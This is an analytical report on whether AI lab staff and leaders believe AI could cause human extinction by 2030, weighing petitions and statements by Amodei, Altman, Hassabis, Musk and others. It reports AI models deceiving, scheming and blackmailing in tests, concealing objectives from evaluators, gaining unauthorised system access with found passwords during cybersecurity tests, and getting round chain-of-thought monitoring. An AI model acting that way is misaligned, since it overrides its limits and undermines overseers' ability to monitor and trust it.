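Some signatories added personal comments that were more explicit. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that in an international race "we will all lose together". Others had different worries. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic used the word "existential" about an American-backed effort and what it would mean for "the liberties of the free world".

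Reports of the number of signatories range from about 1,100 to about 1,400 because people kept signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the total on the first day. The total passed 1,200 on the second day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (Le360, 2026) gives a count of 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. By September, The Next Web was reporting roughly 1,400. Lichtenberg's figure of "more than 1,100", from the same week, matches the list at launch.

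Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, worked out on the first evening what share of staff had signed, with staff totals from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Even if all of the roughly 1,400 later signatories worked at these three companies, the total would rise only to about 5%. The Google row is the least reliable, because many signatories listed their employer only as Google, which has far more than 10,219 employees. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions other signatories from Meta and two smaller labs, Thinking Machines and Inherent.

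These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the LinkedIn staff counts include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a third of Anthropic's staff do technical research and all 546 signatories are among them, about 29% of its researchers had signed by the first evening. The one-third figure is a guess, but the example shows that the share depends heavily on who counts as "building AI".

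The list also includes many senior people, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's co-founders. That fits Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. It would also fit if the organisers had approached famous people first, and thezvi suspects that they did focus on senior staff.

### What do the others think?

In the reports above, eight people replied to Coxon. The three companies that were the main source of signatures have more than 26,000 employees between them. If only 1% of those employees agreed with him, that would be about 260 people, easily enough to produce eight supportive posts. The replies therefore show that some well-placed staff hold the belief, but not whether 2% or 60% of employees share it.

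Five of the eight worked on safety: Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Steele and Turner. Safety researchers know the problem well, but many chose the work because they already feared the outcome. Five of the eight also came from Anthropic, as did nearly half of the July signatories. Coxon had moved there partly because he thought it was more open about the dangers, and others have presumably done the same. People outside the safety teams worry too. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI said when he signed the letter that he used to wish "big training wins" were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

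Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an information cascade, in which people copy those who spoke before them instead of relying on their own judgment, so agreement looks wider than it is. Hubinger replied too early for that to be likely. Wang and Thomas posted about 16 and 21 hours after Coxon, when agreeing with him had become much easier. But a colleague's example can also make people feel safe saying what they already thought. If Thomas's offer of his shares is taken at face value, that explanation seems to fit their posts better.

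The coverage includes no frontier-lab employee who rejected Coxon's claim. The Next Web quoted two people against it, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but neither works at a lab. The closest to dissent came from people who had signed the July letter. An OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping", saw "a thousand beautiful futures" ahead with many superintelligences in them, and described the dangers as "possible tail-risks", meaning unlikely extremes. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but he wanted a plan in case it was. Both wrote before Coxon's thread, so neither was answering him, but their comments show that someone could sign the letter and be much calmer than he was.

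A harsher challenge appeared on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*. One commenter claimed that the heads of the labs keep saying they could cause human extinction, and that most people at their own labs don't take them seriously. Another thought this was pretty normal, and doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. Neither offered any figures, but their account is plausible and consistent with Marks's post. If concern rises with seniority, it must be lower among junior staff, who usually outnumber senior staff. Coxon had said much the same about OpenAI.

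Silence is hard to interpret because people with very different views have reasons for it. Some who agree with Coxon may have feared for their jobs, or for the value of their shares when Anthropic was preparing to go public. Some who disagree may not have wanted to argue with frightened colleagues in front of millions of strangers. Many probably have no firm view. But employees who were sure Coxon was wrong had a strong motive to say so, because he had just publicly accused their employer of gambling with everyone's lives. The lack of prominent objections is therefore weak evidence that few lab staff who follow the debate think the danger is imaginary, and almost no evidence of what other staff think.

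A poll of lab employees would be better evidence than more individual replies, but none of these reporters cited one. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in general by the research group AI Impacts.

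## What had Dario Amodei and others at Anthropic said?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, had already said much of what made Coxon famous. He had written that AI could exterminate humanity, given odds for a very bad outcome, and predicted that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner might be a year or two away. But he gave dates only for the technology's arrival and set no time frame for the very bad outcome. A reader can reach Coxon's claim only by combining these statements and assuming two numbers that Amodei has not supplied.

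### The odds

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, when he said the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. The estimate covered failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or governments, and conflicts that AI might set off. He did not say when this might happen, and he pointed out that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine.

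Many catastrophes on that scale, such as a war over AI or a permanent dictatorship, would leave most people alive. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the 10% to 25% figure more narrowly, as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, which is only one of the outcomes he counted.

He was also talking about systems that did not exist yet. At a conference in November 2024, he said that existing models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk to people, though he noted how quickly they were changing (Fortune, 2024).

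At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, Amodei gave a single figure, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Axios quoted again after Coxon resigned. This is the top of his earlier range, but it is weak evidence that he had become more worried, because the outcome is even vaguer than the one he described in 2023 and he again gave no timeframe.

Four months later Amodei published a much longer account of the dangers, the 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed on 26 January. He gives no overall probability and warns that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but he is far more specific about what could happen. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as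 everyone else. He thinks such a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, so for him the key question is whether AI would choose to.

Yann LeCun, as Amodei understands him, thinks AI can't turn on people, because developers will train it to do what people ask and, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source for a murderous impulse. Amodei replies that models have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests. He is equally critical of people who think disaster is certain. They argue that power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on enough different tasks will learn to seek power and end up disempowering or destroying humanity. Amodei thinks they mistake a neat story for a proof. He says the models he knows don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, and that they pick up a range of human-like motives from the text they are trained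 on.

Amodei's own fear is that training produces strange behaviour that nobody predicted, that some of it will be persistent and some destructive, and that a more capable model can do more damage with it. For example, a model might decide that it should exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or that it is playing a video game and wins by eliminating every other player.

Amodei talked explicitly about extinction seven months before Coxon did, but he was vaguer about how likely it is. He denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable" from first principles, calls it a real risk with a measurable probability, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Those statements are compatible with either a 5% or a 25% chance of disaster.

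After Coxon's thread, Amodei objected to treating the risk as a fixed number at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares that view to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He writes that the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This may sound like a retreat from 25%, but it needn't be one. Suppose the right choices would leave a risk of 1%, and there is an even chance that people make them. An overall risk of 25% then implies a 49% risk if they don't, because

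0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 49% = 25%.

Someone can therefore believe that the risk could be tiny and still be badly frightened, if they doubt that people will choose well.

### The dates

Amodei's forecasts are about what he calls "powerful AI", which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay of October 2024, and defined the same way in January 2026. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to superintelligence but not quite the same, since a single copy could outdo a laureate without *far* exceeding the best humans, though millions of fast copies working together probably would far exceed them.

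Amodei has repeatedly forecast its arrival. The later entries below include *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from February 2026, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he wrote around the middle of that year.

| Date | Setting | When powerful AI could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026, or much later |
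| February 2025 | Statement on the Paris AI summit | Possibly 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | A "decent chance" within one to two years, a "very strong chance" within the next few |
| February 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Roughly even odds within one to three years, about 90% within ten |
| Mid-2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely, if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

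The scaling laws are the observation that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document them, and he bases his predictions on more than ten years of steady improvement. He thinks progress will be faster than that trend implies, because AI now speeds up the work of building better AI. In January he wrote that models able to build their successors on their own might be only one to two years away.

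In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date was 2026, a little over a year away. By mid-2026 it was mid-2027, again about a year away. None of the forecasts has failed, since each allowed for a later arrival. He has been less consistent about the latest date. He first said "almost certainly" by 2030, then a year later made the weaker claim of 90% by 2036. The first forecast was in a short statement aimed at governments, and he may have chosen his words more carefully for the second, which he gave in a long conversation.

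By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. PBS News quoted this passage on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The argument suggests that he expects those levels well before the 2040s, since an extra year or two would matter little if they were that far away.

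### Do the odds and the dates add up to Coxon's sentence?

To get from Amodei's odds to Coxon's claim takes two more steps:

risk of extinction by the deadline = chance of a very bad outcome × share of those outcomes that are extinction × share of the extinctions that come before the deadline.

Amodei has given only the probability of a very bad outcome, which he puts at 10% to 25%. If a fifth of those outcomes are extinction, and half of the extinctions happen by the end of the decade, the risk of extinction by then is 1% to 2.5%. That meets the 1% threshold for the middle reading of Coxon's claim.

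The strong reading requires at least a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, and Amodei's estimates of the chance that things go really badly barely support it. Extinction by then would have to account for at least 40% of his 25% estimate, or all of his 10% estimate.

His January essay suggests the share is well below that. Amodei discusses five kinds of danger. AI acting on its own against people could plausibly cause extinction, and so could terrorists using AI to make a weapon. The other three, a dictatorship with an unbeatable army of drones, mass unemployment, and the upheaval that follows very fast scientific progress, could leave nearly everyone alive. He was also "likely substantially more" worried about governments and other large actors using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy.

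The harms Amodei has put dates on are usually smaller than extinction. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. By January 2026 he thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. He thought the risk of a major attack, added up over "a few years", was serious, and that such an attack could kill millions. That would be one of the worst events in history, though more than 99% of people could survive it.

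In September, Amodei gave his shortest timeline. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He did not say when the harm would extend to killing everyone.

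Amodei describes mirror life more concretely than any other route to extinction. Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are the mirror image of those in natural organisms. Possibly nothing on Earth could digest them, so in the worst case they could spread until they crowded out all other life. Scientists who warned about them in 2024 thought someone could plausibly create them within "one to few decades". Amodei adds that an AI far more capable than any in January 2026 might work out how to do it much sooner. He gives no year, and presents the risk as obscure but deserving attention because the consequences would be so large.

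Amodei came closest in his policy essay to saying when AI might threaten everyone. He writes that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful AI systems resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and are "a threat to humanity". But this is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so it fits the weak reading of Coxon's deadline.

Amodei remarks in a footnote to the January essay that many of AI's consequences for society may come a few years after the technology itself. He was thinking mainly of jobs. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the danger presumably begins then. But if a similar delay applies to AI that turns against people, the worst of it could come in the 2030s, after Coxon's deadline.

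### Kaplan's deadline and Clark's fear

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave a timeframe similar to Coxon's. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called this the "ultimate risk" and said it could set off a hugely beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned up to about human level, but concerned about what happens beyond it.

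Kaplan and Coxon were worried about the same step in the same few years. But Kaplan's date is for a decision that people could still get right, and the bad outcome he described was loss of control, which may or may not kill anyone. He also spoke of humanity making the decision, while Coxon, in complaining about an "endgame" launched from a private company's Slack, was objecting that humanity would not get to make it. The decision seems to have come early. Nine months after Kaplan's interview, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

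Jack Clark, another co-founder, has been more open about his fear of AI than about dates. In October 2025 he published a speech in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine, and said he was deeply afraid. His June 2026 post with Marina Favaro is evidence about how close AI self-improvement was, but gives little indication of whether he expected it to kill anyone.

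### "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him"

According to paddo, Amodei said this to CNN on 13 September, five days after Coxon's thread and the day after publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It is a remarkable thing for a chief executive to say about a former employee who has just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. But it is weaker evidence for Coxon's most famous sentence. The thread made claims across seven posts, and Amodei could agree that the companies are racing, that self-improving AI is dangerous and that the industry needs to slow down without thinking that everyone might be dead by 2030. paddo concludes from the quotation that the two men never disagreed about the danger. They clearly agree about its nature, but Amodei didn't say in the quotation how likely he thinks it is or how soon it might come.

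Amodei's essays show more clearly where he and Coxon differ. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Coxon wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. Amodei admits to many mistakes but thinks the company's record validates its overall strategy. Coxon's talk of gambling is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's dislike of the dice comparison, since gamblers usually can't improve their odds after placing a bet.

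On the same day as the CNN interview, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. This lends some support to Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press. Amodei probably did not mean himself, because he had written in January that he had always tried to tell the truth about the situation humanity is in. In the CBS interview, he also called the exponential pace of development a "warning sign" and said that "we need to slow down".

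Anthropic's official statement was much blander than its chief executive's comments. Paddo reported that the company told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* added that Anthropic linked its safety work to its support for industry-wide measures. The company was responding to Coxon's charge of irresponsibility and did not say what its staff believe.

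### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic addressed that point seven weeks later in its prospectus, the document a company must file to inform investors before it first sells shares to the public. In the prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization", as Nolan reported. The company had also published a redacted risk report in August, which Amodei cited as part of its effort to inform the public.

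This is probably about as close as a company will come to officially confirming Coxon's claim about what the people building AI believe, but it is much weaker than what he said. "Existential" is broader than extinction, and the warning as Nolan quotes it includes no date or probability and doesn't indicate how many employees are concerned.

Companies also write the risk section of a prospectus defensively. A firm is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed, so it has a reason to list even remote ones. Anthropic listed many. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, although the section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no risk of human extinction to discuss, runs to 50,400. The phrase "within our organization" is harder to explain as legal caution, because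 Anthropic could have protected itself just as well by warning that the technology is dangerous, without admitting that its own people are worried.

Some of the other warnings are more specific. Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could interfere with the training of later ones. Models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Coxon had made a similar point to Axios about models that recognise when they are being tested.

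Mills also reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read a person's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of AI turning against people.

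Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. In this warning, the company must have meant a disaster short of human extinction, because only survivors could file claims.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, did include a date. Anthropic wrote that AI might have as much impact as the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within the coming decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It did not know whether making advanced AI safe would be easy, very hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic thought its job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world in time to stop. The coming decade ran to 2033, and the date was again for AI's impact, not for a catastrophe. Three and a half years later, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,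 and the company still could not rule out that making advanced AI safe was impossible.

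## What had the leaders of other AI companies said?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015, months before he co-founded the company, that advanced AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In July 2026, about six weeks before Coxon's thread, he called the odds of it wiping out humanity "very low". Statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have been similarly mixed. Several accept that AI could cause human extinction, and several expect superintelligence within a few years, but hardly any of them has combined these views into a forecast for this decade.

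### The sentence they signed in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence declaring that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The heads of three leading labs had therefore publicly warned of extinction more than three years before Coxon did. Other signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer. Neither Elon Musk nor Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had signed when the statement was published.

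The statement gives no probability or date. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% over a century could have signed it sincerely, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, roughly the official death toll of covid-19. The organisers kept it short because they thought people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a single sentence gave signatories little to disagree with.

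The July 2026 letter from lab employees conveys urgency but does not mention extinction. Someone who signed both documents has acknowledged the danger in one and the urgency in the other, but has not said in either that everyone might be dead by 2030.

### Altman's "very low"

Altman's early warnings were the starkest. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). The remark sounds half like a joke, so "most likely" is not good evidence of a considered estimate above 50%.

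In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May he told the US Senate that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (quoted in Geudens 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*). Two weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk.

Since then Altman has avoided numbers. In October 2025 he said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously. On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low", declined to give even a range, and said that anyone with an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

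Altman said this about nine days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, so he knew about it. "Very low" is hard to interpret, because some people would use the phrase for 3% and others only for one in a million. But the question had no deadline, and the risk up to 2030 cannot be larger than the risk over all time. If Altman meant anything below 1%, he does not believe even the middle reading of Coxon's claim.

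After the thread, Altman talked more about danger, but mostly about dangers that humanity could survive. He named two of them in a post on X about how AI progress "could go very badly", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. One is that humans lose control of AI, which he called unacceptable. The other is that one person, company or country uses a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else.

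He also spoke to Fortune's editor-in-chief on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned. He told her that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop, according to *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). He thinks OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that people can control and monitor it. Perhaps he can be alarmed and still call the odds very low because he expects OpenAI to stop in time. In November he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

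Then in October Altman talked to Politico about the trade-offs people should accept for AI. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, found his remarks chilling. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* quotes him in its headline as saying "the world should accept some bad things happening". He presumably did not mean extinction, given what he had told Fortune a few weeks earlier.

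Altman has been much more open about when superintelligence will come. In September 2024 he thought it possible within "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", in an essay quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). At a summit in India in February 2026, he said early versions might be only a couple of years away. OpenAI's plan is consistent with that. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the thread, sets out its aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. The company's target for this is March 2028.

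So Altman now expects superintelligence sooner than he used to, but he speaks about extinction in milder terms. Coxon would probably say that this is an executive trying to "sound sensible". But Altman may also have become more confident that the problem can be solved, and we can't tell from his public remarks which explanation is right.

### "Extreme caution"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a better source than Altman on what people at the company think about the technology, because he directs the research and wrote about it at length. His essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) was published on 6 September, so he was not responding to Coxon. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results from a new way of training models to reason. They sat in the office trying to absorb that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their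 lifetime.

Three years later he has "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. He thinks that if nothing changes, AI systems over the next few years will probably make leaps in capability at least as large as the recent ones and increasingly drive their own development. He writes that this "is a time that calls for extreme caution".

Pachocki's reasons are technical. Developers can reward a model for behaving well in training, but a smarter model will face situations unlike any it was trained on, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how its values will carry over. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. He says this safeguard is weakening. Models now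 mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". This is close to what Hubinger admitted about Anthropic two days later. But Pachocki never mentions extinction. He writes about rogue agents that trick or blackmail people, engineered pathogens, and keeping humans in control of the future, and he attaches no probability to any of them. A reader could conclude that he fears everyone's death, or that he fears a future in which people survive but have little say.

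Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after the thread. He was more explicit about deaths. He expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die" as a result, Axios reported. He also thought that a rapid acceleration in capabilities could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to The Next Web.

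This is the closest any OpenAI figure came to endorsing Coxon's claim, including its date. But Christiano wrote "most people", which could leave hundreds of millions alive. His prediction also depends on somebody building superintelligence before the alignment work is done, which he does not treat as certain. He had spent years warning about AI before he took the seat, so his view is poor evidence of what OpenAI's existing leaders believed, though they did choose him.

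### DeepMind and xAI

Hassabis refuses to give a number for much the same reason as Altman. He thinks a number would imply a precision nobody has. But he used stronger words when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in July 2025, calling the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". At Davos in January 2026 he stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He has not said how long after that a catastrophe might come.

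Legg, his co-founder, has given both numbers, and they happen to fit together. In a written interview for the forum LessWrong in May 2011, he was asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction. He separated extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For the second he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In the same interview he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated that date in 2023. Multiplying the two gives

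0.5 × 5% = 2.5% and 0.5 × 50% = 25%

as the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2028 and kills everyone within a year, which is to say by the end of 2029. Legg never did this multiplication in public. The range is so wide that it mostly expresses ignorance, and the estimate of extinction is 15 years old, from a time when DeepMind was a start-up and language models could barely write a paragraph. Even so, it is remarkable that the only lab leader whose figures lead directly to Coxon's deadline supplied most of them when Coxon was about 12.

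Musk, who founded xAI, has given the best-known estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity. Axios gave it as up to 20%, and Shontell as hovering between 10% and 20%. When Musk told a conference in March 2024 that AI might end humanity, he put the chance at about 10% or 20% and said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton. Articles that list the two men side by side therefore make their estimates look independent, although Musk was at least partly deferring to Hinton.

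Musk gave no date for human extinction, but his timeline for the technology is the shortest of any lab leader's. At Davos in January 2026, he expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity by about 2030 or 2031. If a tenth of a 10% risk falls before the end of 2030, that gives the 1% that the middle reading requires, and a tenth is a modest assumption given his dates. However, Musk has missed many of his technological deadlines, most notably for self-driving cars.

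### The leaders who don't talk about extinction

Zuckerberg has written about superintelligence without mentioning that it might kill anyone. In a public letter of July 2025, he wrote that it was "now in sight" and that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. He seemed more worried about a few companies using it to automate all valuable work.

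Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in 2025 to lead Meta's AI work, has taken the danger more seriously in print. A few months before joining, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper treats the loss of control over self-improving AI as a threat to national security and proposes that countries deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It does not estimate the probability of extinction.

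Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025, was for many years the company's most prominent voice on the subject. He put the risk below 0.01%, less than the chance that an asteroid wipes people out. But Meta AI's current chief scientist signed the July letter, so LeCun's view no longer shows what the company's senior researchers think.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects talk of extinction. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading stories about the end of the world, which he compared to science fiction. After Coxon's thread, a quotation circulated in which Huang called the idea "outlandish", but paddo looked for a primary source and found none.

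Huang does not seem to think the technology is far off. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called OpenAI's Astra model AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Fortune defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work. He and Musk disagree much more about what such systems will do than about when they will arrive. Nvidia also sells chips to nearly every company developing advanced AI and would lose a great deal from a slowdown. Because Nvidia is a supplier to the AI labs, Huang is one of "the people building AI" only in a broad sense.

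### Which readings of Coxon's sentence does this support?

The table sets out each leader's clearest statement about the danger, which for some of them is several years old.

| Leader | When | Event named | Probability | Date for the event | Date for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | "Very low" | None | Early versions by about 2028 |
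| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | September 2026 | Humans lose control of the future | None | None | None; AI increasingly drives its own development in the "next few years" |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | September 2026 | Permanent loss of control; "most people could die" | None | Possibly the very near term | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | AI catastrophe | "Probably non-negligible" | None | 50% for human-level AI by 2030 |
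| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | May 2011 | Human extinction | 5% to 50%, given human-level AI | Within a year of human-level AI | 50% for human-level AI by 2028 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10% to 20% | None | Smarter than any person by 2027 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | "Novel safety concerns" | None | None | "In sight" |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | March 2025 | Loss of control | None | None | None |
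| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Rejects end-of-the-world talk | None | None | None |

In its weak reading, Coxon's claim is that some of the people building AI do not rule out extinction, and this is true of the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. His deadline also holds in a weak sense, because Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Musk all think there is a good chance that the kind of AI they consider dangerous, AI that matches or surpasses people, will arrive by about 2030.

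The middle reading has less support. It requires at least a 1% chance of extinction, or something about as bad, by the end of 2030. Legg's figures meet it and Musk's probably do. Christiano's would too if he still puts the chance of an AI takeover at anything like the 10% to 20% he gave in 2023, because a permanent loss of control is about as bad as extinction under this reading. Hassabis could be above or below 1%. Altman is probably below it, if he meant "very low" in the ordinary sense.

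On the strong reading of Coxon's claim, a majority of executives put the chance of extinction before 2030 at 10% or more. Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly put it that high. Legg's estimates reach 10% only if he puts the chance of extinction after human-level AI at 20% or more, because he gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in time. Coxon would reply that executives are franker in private. He may be right, but then his word is the only evidence for the strong reading.

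### Is OpenAI less worried than Anthropic?

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had. He had worked at both companies, so his comparison is worth considering, but one person's account isn't enough to establish it.

Altman and Amodei appear to disagree, since Altman called the risk "very low" and Amodei put it at up to 25%. However, the reporter asked Altman only about AI wiping out humanity, while Amodei's figure covers a much wider set of disasters. Amodei's estimate for extinction alone could be as low as a few per cent, which some people would call very low. The two men may differ more in their willingness to give a number than in how dangerous they think AI is.

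Pachocki's essay counts against the contrast. He writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Two days later Coxon also used the verb "internalize", for something he said many of Pachocki's colleagues had failed to do. Axios noted that Altman and others at OpenAI had warned of a scary, uncontrollable phase just days before Coxon resigned, so they were not following his lead. Fortune reports that OpenAI had by then paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards.

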